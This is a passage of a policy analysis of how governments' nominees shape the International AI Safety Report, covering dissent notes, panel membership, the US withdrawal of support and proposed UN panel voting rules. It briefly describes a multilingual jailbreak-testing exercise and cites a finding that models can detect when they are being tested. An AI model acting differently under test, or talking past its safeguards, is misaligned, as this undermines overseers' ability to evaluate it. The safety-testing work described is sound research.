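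The OECD had gained a seat on the panel by January 2025. According to the July 2025 membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, nominees also have the task of helping to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, which the 2024 rules do not mention. A short update published in October 2025, between annual editions, stated that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the panel does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach. The 2026 edition repeats this.

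The new wording makes it easier for an official to take part, since nobody can read a comment on a cyberattack study as support for a new law. It also gives the writers a reason to disregard a complaint that a paragraph would be awkward for a ministry. But it does not settle whether nominees to the 2026 edition kept the right to a dissent note, nominees' strongest right under the old rules.

### What a panel without a veto gives up

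The design's clearest benefit is that no government can block a finding or delay publication. Writing for the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in late January, OpenAI shared early results for its new model o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a Chair's note that described the results and warned readers that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended. If the report had needed line-by-line approval from governments, he would probably have had to reconvene them or leave the results out.

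The corresponding weakness is that no government has agreed to the report's contents. The 2025 disclaimer states that the report does not represent the views of any government that supported it, or even those of the Chair. The 2026 disclaimer softens this to "does not necessarily represent", but it still doesn't commit anyone to the contents.

Publicity for the report has sometimes suggested that countries have a larger role than the rules give them. In the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* (2024), Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", although the rules let their nominees only advise and comment. A year later the UK government called the report "mandated by more than 30 countries", and in 2026 the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report described it as "backed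 by" the panel. The countries asked for a report and the panel advised on it, but readers could easily take these phrases to mean that governments accept the findings.

A nominee on the AI panel who leaves no dissent note may agree with every word, may not have had time to read the draft, or may think a footnote isn't worth the trouble. A diplomat who wants to use the report in a negotiation therefore cannot tell the other side that its own expert accepted the finding. In a climate plenary, by contrast, a delegate who does not object to a sentence has let it through, and other governments can hold the delegate's country to that.

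Because the text does not have to satisfy every government, it serves a government that mainly wants to know what the evidence shows better than one that wants an agreed basis for a treaty. Nominees' promotion of the findings at home may make up for some of the governments' missing commitment, since a nominee who has read the drafts can explain them to ministers. But a nominee who lost an argument over a paragraph will not be keen to promote it, and a professor with no government post may struggle to get a meeting.

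## Whom governments nominated and how the nominees connect to advice at home

Nominees can only persuade the Chair, so what they know and whom they can consult matter. The latest list of nominees with job titles is on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page and dates from 4 July 2025. It has 33 seats, for the 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Two seats, Australia's and the Philippines', were awaiting a nomination.

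### Officials, academics and executives

Sorted by employer, the 28 country nominees fall into three groups:

| Employer | Nominees | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry, minister's office or government agency | 15 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, UAE, UK, US |
| University, research institute or expert body | 11 | Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Netherlands, Republic of Korea, Rwanda, Spain, Ukraine |
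| Company | 2 | Japan, Mexico |

Nominees are grouped by employer, regardless of their training, so the three chief scientific advisers count as officials. Germany's nominee has the title of CEO but runs a research centre, so he counts as a research leader.

Five nominees are hard to classify. Ireland's was a deputy head of the public research funder, and Italy's was a legal expert for an undersecretary of state. Both count as officials because they worked for bodies that carry out government policy. The Dutch and Ukrainian nominees belonged to expert bodies that advise the government, and Rwanda's ran a technology centre. These three count with the academics because none held a post in a ministry. The number of officials could be from 13 to 18, depending on how one classifies these five.

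The Korean entry almost certainly contains a copying error. It describes Kyoung Mu Lee as technical adviser to the "Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy", the exact title of Nigeria's nominee, Olubunmi Ajala. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* places Lee in the department of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University, so Lee counts as an academic here.

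The nominees' ranks and backgrounds varied widely. The three international organisations all sent officials. The UN sent an under-secretary-general, while the UAE sent an associate project manager. The US nominee was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce, and Türkiye's ran the industry ministry's EU and foreign relations. Brazil, China and India sent professors from institutes of computing, automation and data science. A lawyer who may have little to add on a disputed safety test can still notice when a paragraph misdescribes a regulation.

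Bengio and colleagues include the nominees among the "over 100 independent experts" who guided the 2026 edition. "Independent" fairly describes a professor in São Paulo, but it applies less clearly to a ministry's director general, whom the minister can move or dismiss.

### How the panel has changed since July 2025

The newest list, in the February 2026 edition, names 32 panel members but does not give their countries or posts. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted 30 countries in November 2025. By February there were 29, because the United States had left.

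Twenty-eight of the 32 names were already on the July list. Of the four new names, Liming Zhu had filled the Australian seat. The other three, Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght, presumably hold the seats of France, Ireland and the Philippines, which were the only ones left to fill. Assuming that nobody has changed jobs, the representatives of the other 26 countries are 12 officials, 12 academics or research leaders and two executives, so officials may no longer be the largest group.

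Officials have also changed more often than academics. Between January 2025 and February 2026, five of the 15 countries that had sent an official replaced or withdrew that person, compared with one of the 12 that had sent an academic. The numbers are small, but the pattern is unsurprising, since civil servants tend to change posts more often than professors. This turnover is a problem for the panel because a new nominee does not know what the panel argued about last year or why the writers chose a particular wording.

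### Australia: a change of nominee and several other reviewers

Bronwyn Fox of the University of New South Wales held Australia's seat for the January 2025 edition. The seat was vacant in July, and Zhu held it by November, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). He is a research director at Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency, CSIRO.

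The planning phase of the 2026 edition, when the Chair would normally take the panel's advice on scope, ran from February to July 2025. Because of the vacancy, Australia may have had nobody on the panel when Bengio and his colleagues decided to leave out bias, privacy and copyright. The date of Fox's departure is not public, so she may have commented before she left.

Other Australians could comment without going through the nominee. The January 2025 edition thanks Australia's Temporary AI Expert Group, which the government had set up to advise it, along with three organisations:

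- the Gradient Institute, a non-profit research institute;
- Old Ways New, an Indigenous-led consultancy;
- Harmony Intelligence, a company that works on AI safety.

All three also reviewed the 2026 edition, as did Good Ancestors Policy, a charity. The expert group is not listed in 2026. The 2025 acknowledgements list it under "civil society", although it advised the Australian government. Australia's official input to the 2025 edition therefore went beyond its single panel seat.

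The department names its representative and the contributing organisations, but does not say whether Fox or Zhu consulted those organisations or the department before commenting. The climate panel would have required Australia to combine all its comments into one set. For the AI report, Zhu and the Gradient Institute could submit opposing views on the same paragraph, and the Secretariat would have to resolve the conflict. This allows more views to be heard, but makes it hard to identify a single Australian position on a draft.

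### Germany: a nominee who wants a national institute

Germany's nominee, Antonio Krüger, heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). In *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), DFKI's press release on the launch of the 2026 edition, he called for a German AI safety institute to follow the technology and its risks and continuously advise the federal government. "Other major AI nations are one step ahead of us in this regard", he said.

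The panel does not endorse policies, so Krüger was speaking for himself. His appeal suggests that the link between the report and German policy was weak. Germany had joined nine other countries and the EU in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). Nearly two years later, its own nominee still saw no national body responsible for turning such findings into regular advice. The staff of such a body could answer a minister's question within a week, which is hard to do with only a yearly report and one well-placed professor.

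Krüger also has an interest in the outcome, since in the same release he asked for more investment in AI research, which is what DFKI does. His case for an institute may be right, but an official without a research budget to defend could have made it more convincingly. The release does not cover how he prepared his comments on the drafts, so it is unclear whether he consulted a ministry.

### The Netherlands and Ukraine: nominees from advisory bodies

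Haroon Sheikh is a senior research fellow at the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent body that advises the Dutch government on long-term questions. Oleksii Molchanovskyi chairs Ukraine's Expert Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence. Judging by their positions, these two have the best connections of all the academics and research leaders, because Sheikh's colleagues write advice to the government and Molchanovskyi can put a finding on his committee's agenda.

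It is not clear that either used these connections before commenting. The membership list gives only their posts, and the 2025 and 2026 editions do not include the council or the committee among the organisations thanked for reviewing drafts. The connections are probably more useful after publication, when a council can discuss the report freely.

### Confidential drafts and consultation at home

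Confidentiality is one reason nominees might not consult widely. AI Forum New Zealand, an industry association, commented on the January 2025 edition. Because the work was confidential, the forum set up a sub-committee of its executive council to write the response instead of consulting its members. A nominee who received the same draft would have had similar reasons to show it to at most a few trusted colleagues.

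According to the forum, the organisers invited only 80 organisations worldwide to contribute. The finished report thanks 33 civil society and industry reviewers, so many of those invited may not have replied.

The strongest claim of a ministry's involvement comes from the Philippines. SAMENA Trends (2025), a telecoms trade magazine, reported that the country's ICT department "played a key role in the report's development" through its nominee, Dominic Vincent Ligot of the data analytics company CirroLytix. This may mean only that the department chose him. It does not show that officials read the draft or told Ligot what to say. By July, the Philippine seat was vacant.

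None of these cases shows that a nominee consulted a ministry, a national group or an institute before commenting. Some nominees surely did, at least informally. An official such as Denise Wong, who works at Singapore's media and technology regulator, could hardly avoid discussing the subject with colleagues. But other governments have no public record to check whether a country's comment reflects a national view or one person's reading.

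### Promoting the findings at home

The nominees have the task of promoting the findings at home, but there is no set minimum, and they can do this in very different ways. Krüger gave quotations for a press release issued on the day of publication. Spain's nominee, Nuria Oliver, directs the research institute ELLIS Alicante, where *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (de Miguel, 2024) announced her appointment to the panel before it had produced anything.

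Sometimes people other than a country's nominee present the report there. On 15 May 2026 the British Embassy in Seoul hosted an event on the 2026 edition. The embassy organised the event with the UK AI Security Institute and the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a think tank, and Stephen Clare, one of the report's lead writers, presented the findings. KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026) does not include Korea's nominee in its list of speakers and panellists.

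The main Korean contribution came from the Korea AI Safety Institute. Its head, Myuhng-Ju Kim, announced a Korean edition that would add 26 domestic cases to the report's framework, on subjects such as technical safeguards, misuse and reducing false answers. Korean officials will probably find this more useful than a plain translation. However, the international writers' independence does not cover the added cases, so the Korean edition should make clear which parts those writers wrote. Otherwise, a government could use a local edition to give its own programmes the report's authority.

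### Test results from national institutes

States can also contribute by producing evidence. The report's writers do no experiments, but they can cite tests published by a government's AI safety or security institute, whether or not the institute has a seat on the panel. A good test result may influence a paragraph more than a nominee's comment, because the writers can quote it and readers can check it.

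Such evidence is valuable partly because much of the other evidence comes from companies. For example, Bengio and colleagues used success rates from AI developers when they reported in the *Second Key Update* that attackers who have ten attempts can get harmful instructions past a model's safeguards about half the time. International organisations can also supply research. The 2026 edition drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for its scenarios, so the OECD contributed both a nominee and some of the evidence.

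In November 2024 a group of national institutes and the EU launched an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In early 2025 Singapore's institute led one of the network's joint exercises, which tested whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, all of which also had seats on the panel.

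The exercise worked as follows:

1. The teams chose two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
2. They translated test prompts from English into nine other languages, among them Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay, and ended up with more than 6,000 new prompts.
3. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards.
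4. Another AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers who knew the language checked them.

The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied, so the teams recommended keeping human reviewers. They found that literal translation could spoil a test, because a prompt that makes sense in English may refer to something people elsewhere don't recognise.

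The exercise covered only two models, and developers have since replaced both, so its results are weak evidence about AI systems in general. The lessons about method should stay useful for longer. They also show what a country like Kenya can add, since a team in London could not easily have judged whether an answer in Kiswahili was harmful.

Open-weight models also had a practical advantage, because nobody had to ask a company for access. The most capable models are closed, and access to them can depend on another government. In October 2026, *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) relayed a press report that the US government had dropped its request that American companies withhold new models from the UK institute. If the UK can lose early access this way despite its well-staffed institute and close ties to the United States, smaller institutes can count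 on it even less. A panel seat gives weaker evidence but does not depend on a company's cooperation.

### Missing regions and what a small state gains

The panel's membership still follows the guest list of a summit held in 2023. In July 2025 the 30 countries were spread as follows:

| Region | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 9 | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, UK |
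| Asia and the Pacific | 9 | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, Philippines, Republic of Korea, Singapore |
| Middle East | 4 | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, UAE |
| Africa | 3 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Latin America | 3 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico |
| North America | 2 | Canada, United States |

Russia has no seat, and neither does any country in North Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. India is the only South Asian country with a seat. No Nordic or Baltic state has its own nominee, although the EU's seat partly covers most of them. The 2026 edition added no new country.

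A different selection method produces a different geographic spread. IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists experts from at least eight African countries, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Senegal and South Africa, and others from Pakistan, Iran, Russia and Saint Kitts and Nevis. These experts do not represent their governments, so the comparison is about where people come from, not which states are represented.

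A small state with a seat mainly gains early access. Its nominee reads the draft before publication and can question the writers about it, on the same terms as China's or India's nominee. Rwanda, for example, has a nominee, Crystal Rugege, although it has no test results of its own in the network's joint exercise. Two Rwandan organisations, Digital Umuganda and the Certa Foundation's law and innovation centre, also reviewed the 2026 edition.

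A nominee can also bring in evidence that the writers would otherwise miss. The 2026 edition estimates that "likely" fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A nominee with a decent national survey could replace that estimate with data for her own country. This would be more useful than another general remark about inclusion, and no large state is likely to provide it for her.

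However, the gain depends heavily on one person. A small ministry may have nobody else who can read a long technical draft in the time available, and when its nominee leaves, the seat can stay empty for months, as the Philippines' did. Large states lose less from a vacancy because their companies, universities and institutes still supply evidence and reviewers. The most realistic option for small states without a seat is to comment through a civil society group, but that depends on an invitation from the organisers.

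## What national nominees did in the reports of 2024, 2025 and 2026

The published reports identify the nominees but give little detail about what they did. The Secretariat does not appear to have published their comments on any edition, so the evidence comes from acknowledgements, descriptions of the review and one short appendix of dissents. The most notable cases are Ireland, whose nominee had two objections published, and the United States, which commented on drafts of the latest edition and then withheld its support.

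The group of people who commented on drafts grew between the interim report and the latest edition, though the two short updates had few outside readers:

| Edition | Countries on the panel | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 30 | Selected specialists and a few civil society groups |
| First full report, January 2025 | 30 | 19 civil society groups and 14 companies |
| First key update, October 2025 | 30 | Five named specialists |
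| Second key update, November 2025 | 30 | Three named specialists |
| Second full report, February 2026 | 29 | About 70 specialists, 30 civil society groups and 18 companies |

The EU and the UN had seats throughout, and the OECD had one from January 2025. Every edition also had senior advisers.

### Ireland's two objections to the interim report

The interim report came out about six months after the Bletchley summit. Because time was short, Bengio limited input to the panel, the writers, the senior advisers and specialists on particular sections. He excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest. Nominees made up 32 of the 75 experts credited, a larger share than in either of the full reports.

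Ciarán Seoighe, of the public research funder Science Foundation Ireland, twice used his right to add a dissent note. In the first, he objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He feared that readers would think humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would therefore take less notice of the report.

In his second note, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to discuss regulation alongside technical solutions. He also wanted them to explain how human rights assessments can reduce risks before developers build and release a system, and he considered the lack of such an explanation "a significant omission".

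Neither note disputes a finding. Seoighe objected to the overall impression, though he conceded that the text already described the future as open. (The executive summary states that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable".) Such an objection is hard to settle with evidence, and one more reassuring sentence would not have changed the impression.

The appendix also shows how the organisers handled some points that the rules leave open. It names Seoighe and his country, summarises his views in about 150 words and prints no reply from the Chair. It comes between the Chair's closing note and the glossary, so a minister who read only the executive summary would have missed it. The views may have been Seoighe's own, although printing "Ireland" beside his name makes them look like a national position.

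### The first full report brings in companies

Bengio ended the May 2024 interim report by inviting companies and civil society groups to submit evidence. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* credited 14 companies as reviewers, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu. OpenAI joined them in 2026. Companies know things about their models that ministries don't, so including them probably improved the text, but it also brought back the conflicts of interest that Bengio had wanted to avoid.

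The contents list of the 2025 edition has no section for differing views. The rules also allowed dissents in footnotes, so this does not prove that all 33 nominees were satisfied. Near the front, the contributors state jointly that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". This sentence, which also appeared in the interim report, does not specify the questions or who is on which side. The equivalent pages of the 2026 edition do not repeat it.

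It is hard to tell whether Seoighe's notes changed anything. The introduction gained a remark that AI helps people and organisations in most of its uses. His notes may have contributed to that, but the British and French ministers who wrote the joint foreword also wanted to stress AI's opportunities. The contents list includes manipulation of public opinion and the societal challenges that policymakers face, but the interim report had already covered similar subjects. There is no section on education or human rights assessments, so he got at most part of what he asked for.

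### Two short updates in the autumn of 2025

In October 2025 Bengio and his colleagues began publishing key updates between the yearly editions. The first appeared in a UK government research series, and Bengio explains in its foreword that AI can change significantly within months and sometimes weeks. It covers new capabilities and what they mean for risk, and the November update covers safeguards and risk management.

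The updates added to the panel's work. Its members had reviewed two reports between the start of 2024 and the summer of 2025, then had three to review between October and February. There were also fewer reviewers outside the panel. The first update credits five outside specialists for comments and the second credits three, and neither lists a company or civil society group as a reviewer. All eight specialists are also listed as reviewers of the 2026 edition.

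The statement that the panel "provided technical feedback only" first appeared in the October update. Technical feedback would include telling the writers that a figure is out of date or that a study does not support a claim. Nominees had a broader role in 2024, when they helped shape the scope. Neither of Seoighe's notes would count as technical feedback, since one was about tone and the other mostly about missing subjects. Either nominees stopped giving advice of that kind, or they gave it during planning and the statement covers only their comments on drafts.

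The second update, published a month later and also under UK government copyright, was the first to use the softer disclaimer with the word "necessarily", which the 2026 edition kept. The change may just be careful drafting, because some governments presumably agree with most of the findings. But it removed the clearest statement that governments had not adopted the text.

### How reviewers handled the 2026 draft

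In 2026, outside specialists commented on early drafts before the panel saw a consolidated one. The writers and the Chair then used the comments "where appropriate" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The specialists are presumably the roughly 70 people whom the report thanks as informal reviewers, including the labour economist David Autor and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. They commented before the nominees did, when the text was easiest to change. If a nominee thought the section on jobs understated the risk of unemployment, for example, labour economists might already have persuaded the writers to tone down an earlier version, and she would need better evidence than theirs to reverse the change.

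Having specialists review the draft first saves nominees from spending time on mistakes a specialist could have caught. Nominees can then contribute most where specialists know least, for example on how a law works in their own country or on data that only a national statistics office holds.

The description of the review does not mention dissent notes, which the UK government's 2024 rules had guaranteed for the first report. The contents list again has no section for differing views.

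### What the narrower scope left out

Bengio argued for limiting the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI because careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest. The 2026 edition has eight sections on particular risks, down from 13 in 2025. It dropped the sections on bias, environmental impacts, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the global divide in AI research. Of the six 2025 sections on risks to society as a whole, only the one on jobs remains, joined by a new one on human autonomy. The writers also added a section on how societies can build resilience.

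Countries with few AI companies of their own lost more than others, and several of them have seats on the panel. They have the most at stake in the divide between countries that benefit from AI and those that do not, which Bengio had singled out in 2024 as needing more detail. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in his foreword that the new edition reviews "concentration of power", but the contents list has no section on it.

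The scope also moved away from what Ireland's nominee had requested. The Bletchley Declaration mentions both frontier risks and wider concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy. Bengio and colleagues chose to cover frontier risks and left the wider concerns largely to others. Seoighe was still on the panel when the planning phase ended in July 2025, so he may have had a chance to object. Bengio mentions "extensive consultation" but does not say whom he consulted, and there is no public record of how the nominees felt about the change.

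The narrower scope probably also made the report less contentious. Many governments have laws or court cases on privacy and copyright, so their officials would have had reasons to argue over those sections. The choice of subjects may affect who reviews the report. Shutterstock, which licenses photographs and has an interest in copyright, reviewed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. A government that wants a current summary of AI's effects on privacy or the environment now needs another source.

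### How the United States withheld its support

The United States took part from the start. Its first nominee was Saif M. Khan. In February 2024, de Miguel described him as a senior adviser on critical and emerging technologies at the Department of Commerce. Khan was on the panel for both the interim report and the first full report, which came out nine days after Donald Trump returned to office.

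In February 2025 the United States declined to sign any of the three policy statements at the Paris summit. It argued that excessive restrictions on AI could hold back economic growth, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But the United States stayed on the panel. By July the membership list of the *International AI Safety Report* included a new American nominee, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department who worked on AI and technology. The Trump administration therefore seems to have filled the seat after the summit, or at least to have kept it.

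The final list in February 2026 did not include the United States. TIME reported that the Trump administration had "declined to sign off" on the report. Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support the final version, though he said it had given feedback on earlier ones. The Commerce Department did not reply when a journalist asked about the decision.

The American comments are not public, and neither is the name of whoever wrote them. It is also unclear what signing involved, because the 2024 rules don't require governments to sign anything. The organisers may have asked each government to confirm that its name could appear.

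The two main guesses about the motive are that the administration objected to something in the report, or that it was withdrawing from international commitments in general. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and it also asked for a recorded vote when the UN General Assembly appointed its AI panel.

The second guess fits the timing better, and the report contains no policy recommendations that an American official would have needed to reject. However, a government that had already decided to leave would have had little reason to comment on drafts. Perhaps the decision came late, or from people more senior than those who had read the text. The refusal to sign in Paris does not show which guess is right, because the UK also declined to sign but continued to run the report's Secretariat.

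The United States does not support the 2026 report, but this had little practical effect on the text. The report came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the India summit. Its writers included people from Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its reviewers included Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The final version may even reflect some of the American government's comments.

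The political loss was greater, because most of the leading AI developers are American. A government that wants to use the report in talks with Washington can no longer point out that an American nominee advised on it. Readers also learn very little from the way the United States left. It put no objection on record that the writers could answer or take into account in a later edition, whereas anyone can read Seoighe's two notes and decide whether he was right.

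### What it means for a government to "back" the report

Descriptions of the governments' role range from accurate to plainly wrong. In October 2025, the PR Newswire press release *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* described the report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report later claimed only the panel's backing. TIME made the strongest claim, writing that 30 governments and international organisations had "cosigned" the report.

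The UK government has also overstated what nominees do. On its page for Bengio's interim report, it says the panel had "overseen" the work, although the panel's role is only to advise. On its page for the 2025 edition, it includes the nominees among the 100 experts who wrote the report. Further down, it attributes the writing to a group of academics, which is much closer to the truth.

For the 2026 report, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative, Bengio and colleagues write on Bengio's website. The phrase "more than 30 countries and international organisations" is correct for 2026 only because it includes the three organisations, but it is easy to misread as meaning more than 30 countries.

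A government can support the report, for instance by supplying a nominee or staff, without agreeing with its findings. The disclaimer leaves each government free to reject any of them after publication, such as the claim that safety tests have become less reliable because models can detect when someone is testing them.

The American refusal to support an edition suggests that the 29 governments that stayed on the list were at least willing to be associated with it. Their support means more if they chose it deliberately. A minister in one country may have read a briefing and agreed, while in another nobody senior may have noticed. Because no procedure for signing has been published, outsiders cannot tell which governments made a deliberate choice.

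Instead of "backed by 30 governments", journalists could accurately write that nominees from 29 countries and three international organisations advised on the report.

### How governments have used the reports

The reports' main official use has been at summits. The interim report went to the Seoul summit in 2024, the first full report to Paris in 2025 and the second to India in 2026. The UK government also published the executive summaries of the first two in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. These and English are the official languages of the UN, so officials in many countries without a nominee can read at least the main findings in a language they work in.

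Some governments present the report to their own citizens. Australia's industry department has a page on the 2025 edition that explains in plain terms what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them. The department was still updating the page in June 2026. The Korean edition is more ambitious because it uses domestic cases to adapt the findings to local needs.

Ministers have also discussed the findings in public. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a session on the new edition at the India summit, where Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, compared AI with aviation. She said Singapore builds no aircraft but could not run a busy airport without caring about how others build and maintain them. Likewise, a small state that wants its people to use AI has to take an interest in its safety.

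Teo wanted governments to turn scientific findings into "operable guardrails", which often means standards or laws. She warned that badly targeted rules could slow innovation and give citizens a false sense of protection. Her example of quick action was a law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone reports them.

Teo's example does not show that the report changed Singaporean policy. Singapore passed the law in 2025, before the second edition came out, and she did not credit the first edition with it. She used the report to explain a problem that her government was already dealing with. This use is worthwhile and probably common, but it shows less influence than a government changing its plans because of a finding.

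Such cases would be hard to identify even if they existed, because the report makes no recommendations whose adoption could be checked. An official may read the chapter on cyberattacks and ask for more money for the national cybersecurity agency without mentioning where the idea came from. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview Transformer published on the day of the 2026 launch, Bengio said the ball was "in policymakers' hands", so he seems to think governments have yet to do their part.

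### Plans for the next edition

At the India summit, Bengio said he was committed to supporting further reports. The 2024 rules called for a review of the panel's membership after each AI safety summit. The organisers could use similar reviews to admit new countries or invite the United States back.

Bengio also suggested a change that could matter more to nominees. According to Digital Watch, he thinks scientists could fill the gap between the scientific evidence and legislators' decisions by setting out policy options and their likely consequences without choosing between them. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and former White House science official, also saw the gap but wanted the report itself to remain evidence-based.

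Ministers would probably find such options useful, because they often know that a risk is serious but not what they could do about it or what each measure would cost. Including these options would also partly meet Seoighe's 2024 request for regulatory approaches to appear beside technical ones.

The report could attract the kind of dispute that the climate authors faced in Berlin, because choosing which options to list is itself political. Some governments would be annoyed whether or not the list included licences for AI developers. Nominees would also find it harder to limit themselves to technical feedback, because an estimate of what licensing would cost is partly a technical matter and partly an argument about whether to do it.

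## Two proposed designs that divide the work between states and scientists

Two groups of researchers have proposed designs that fall between the climate panel, where a single government can hold up a sentence, and the AI report, where the Chair can overrule all the nominees at once. In 2024 Pouget and colleagues proposed two separate reports, one shaped by states and one led by scientists. A year later three Oxford researchers proposed a single UN body in which scientists would write the text and states could change it by a two-thirds vote. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, a research centre, was involved in both proposals.

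### The three tiers of the Oxford proposal

In March 2025 Costa Rica and Spain, which led the UN negotiations on a scientific panel for AI, circulated a first draft of the resolution. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary from a civil society project, gives the outline. The Secretary-General would appoint a committee of 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40 people to contribute to their work. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, kept the experts but replaced the 40 people with 40 states:

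| Body | Members | Main tasks | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council | 40 states, elected for three years | Approve the experts, amend and approve the annual report | Three a year |
| Expert Committee | 15 to 20 experts, on renewable two-year terms | Appoint and lead the working groups, draft the annual report | Monthly |
| Four working groups | 15 to 20 experts each | Write reports on their own subjects | Every two weeks |

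The working groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on the economy and society, access to the technology, and its use for the UN's development goals. Morse and colleagues chose this range to interest many kinds of state, including those that may have no view on loss of control over AI but care about using it for irrigation.

A report would go through these steps:

1. The UN's digital office runs an open call, and the Secretary-General proposes a list of experts for the council to approve.
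2. Each working group publishes a report and, six months later, an update. It can also publish short reports on urgent subjects. None of these needs the council's approval.
3. The Expert Committee combines the groups' findings into an annual draft, which should include every credible position. It hears from one advisory council of companies and another of civil society groups.
4. Any state on the council can add a footnote of dissent. The council votes on proposed amendments and then on the whole report.
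5. The panel releases the report at the UN's yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

States would therefore act at the beginning and the end but take no part in the writing. The Expert Committee would also exclude anyone who currently works for a government or a company, or earns significant consulting fees from one. That rule would have disqualified the 15 officials and both executives on the AI report's panel in July 2025. Each working group, though, could include up to three members with ties to industry.

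### How many states it takes to change a sentence

Suppose the experts' draft contains the sentence "Open-weight models make misuse harder to prevent," and some states want to change it to "Open-weight models can make some kinds of misuse harder to prevent." The change needs the votes of two-thirds of the 40 states, so at least 27 have to support it, and 14 can block it. If it gets fewer than 27 votes, the experts' sentence stays.

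Morse and colleagues do not specify whether the two-thirds refers to all 40 members or only to those that vote. They cite the General Assembly as a precedent, and there the difference matters. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, important decisions, and amendments to them, need two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and a member that abstains does not count as voting. With 40 states, the two readings give different results once some of them abstain or stay away:

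| For the change | Against | Not voting | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of those voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 13 | 0 | Changed | Changed |
| 26 | 14 | 0 | Kept | Kept |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | Kept | Changed |
| 14 | 7 | 19 | Kept | Changed |

The last row is the extreme case. The Assembly can take a decision when a majority of its members are present, which for a council of 40 would be 21. Two-thirds of 21 is 14, so about a third of the council could rewrite a finding when many delegations were absent. Requiring two-thirds of all 40 members would be safer, especially since small delegations are the most likely to miss a meeting.

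A climate plenary works by consensus, so none of these votes would settle the matter there, and a deadlock can end with the sentence deleted. In the Oxford design the experts' text is the default, so a deadlock leaves the sentence in place. This default probably matters more than the exact threshold. A state that dislikes a finding has to persuade 26 others, whereas in the climate panel it could refuse to agree.

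The experts would also lose some protection. Under consensus, one sympathetic government can defend a sentence against all the others, whereas under the Oxford rule 27 states could overrule the Expert Committee. States could add footnotes, as could the company and civil society councils if their members were unanimous, but the proposal gives the committee no such right. If the states rewrote a finding, the original version would stay in the report only if a state or one of those two councils put it in a footnote.

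Morse and colleagues also do not explain what happens if the report fails the final vote. The council has to approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds. If 25 states tried to soften the sentence on open-weight models and lost, they could vote against the report, leaving it with 15 of the 27 votes it needs. Even 14 states could block it, and the threat alone might win them the wording they wanted. The working groups' reports would already be public, so the evidence would still be available. A rule that let the committee publish its draft marked "not approved" would make the threat much weaker.

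### Bloc voting on scientific findings

States often vote with their allies, regardless of the evidence. Oweke's former negotiating bloc, the Group of 77 and China, has 134 of the UN's 193 members. If council seats were divided in proportion to UN membership, the bloc would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, one more than it would need to change any sentence. The other countries would hold about 12, two fewer than they would need to block a change.

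The actual shares of seats would depend on the elections. Morse and colleagues suggest reserving three or four seats for each of the five regional groups, which would leave 20 to 25 open. The Assembly, where the bloc has a majority, would fill those seats. Morse and colleagues also want a norm that the leading AI countries always have a seat, since a panel without them would lose credibility.

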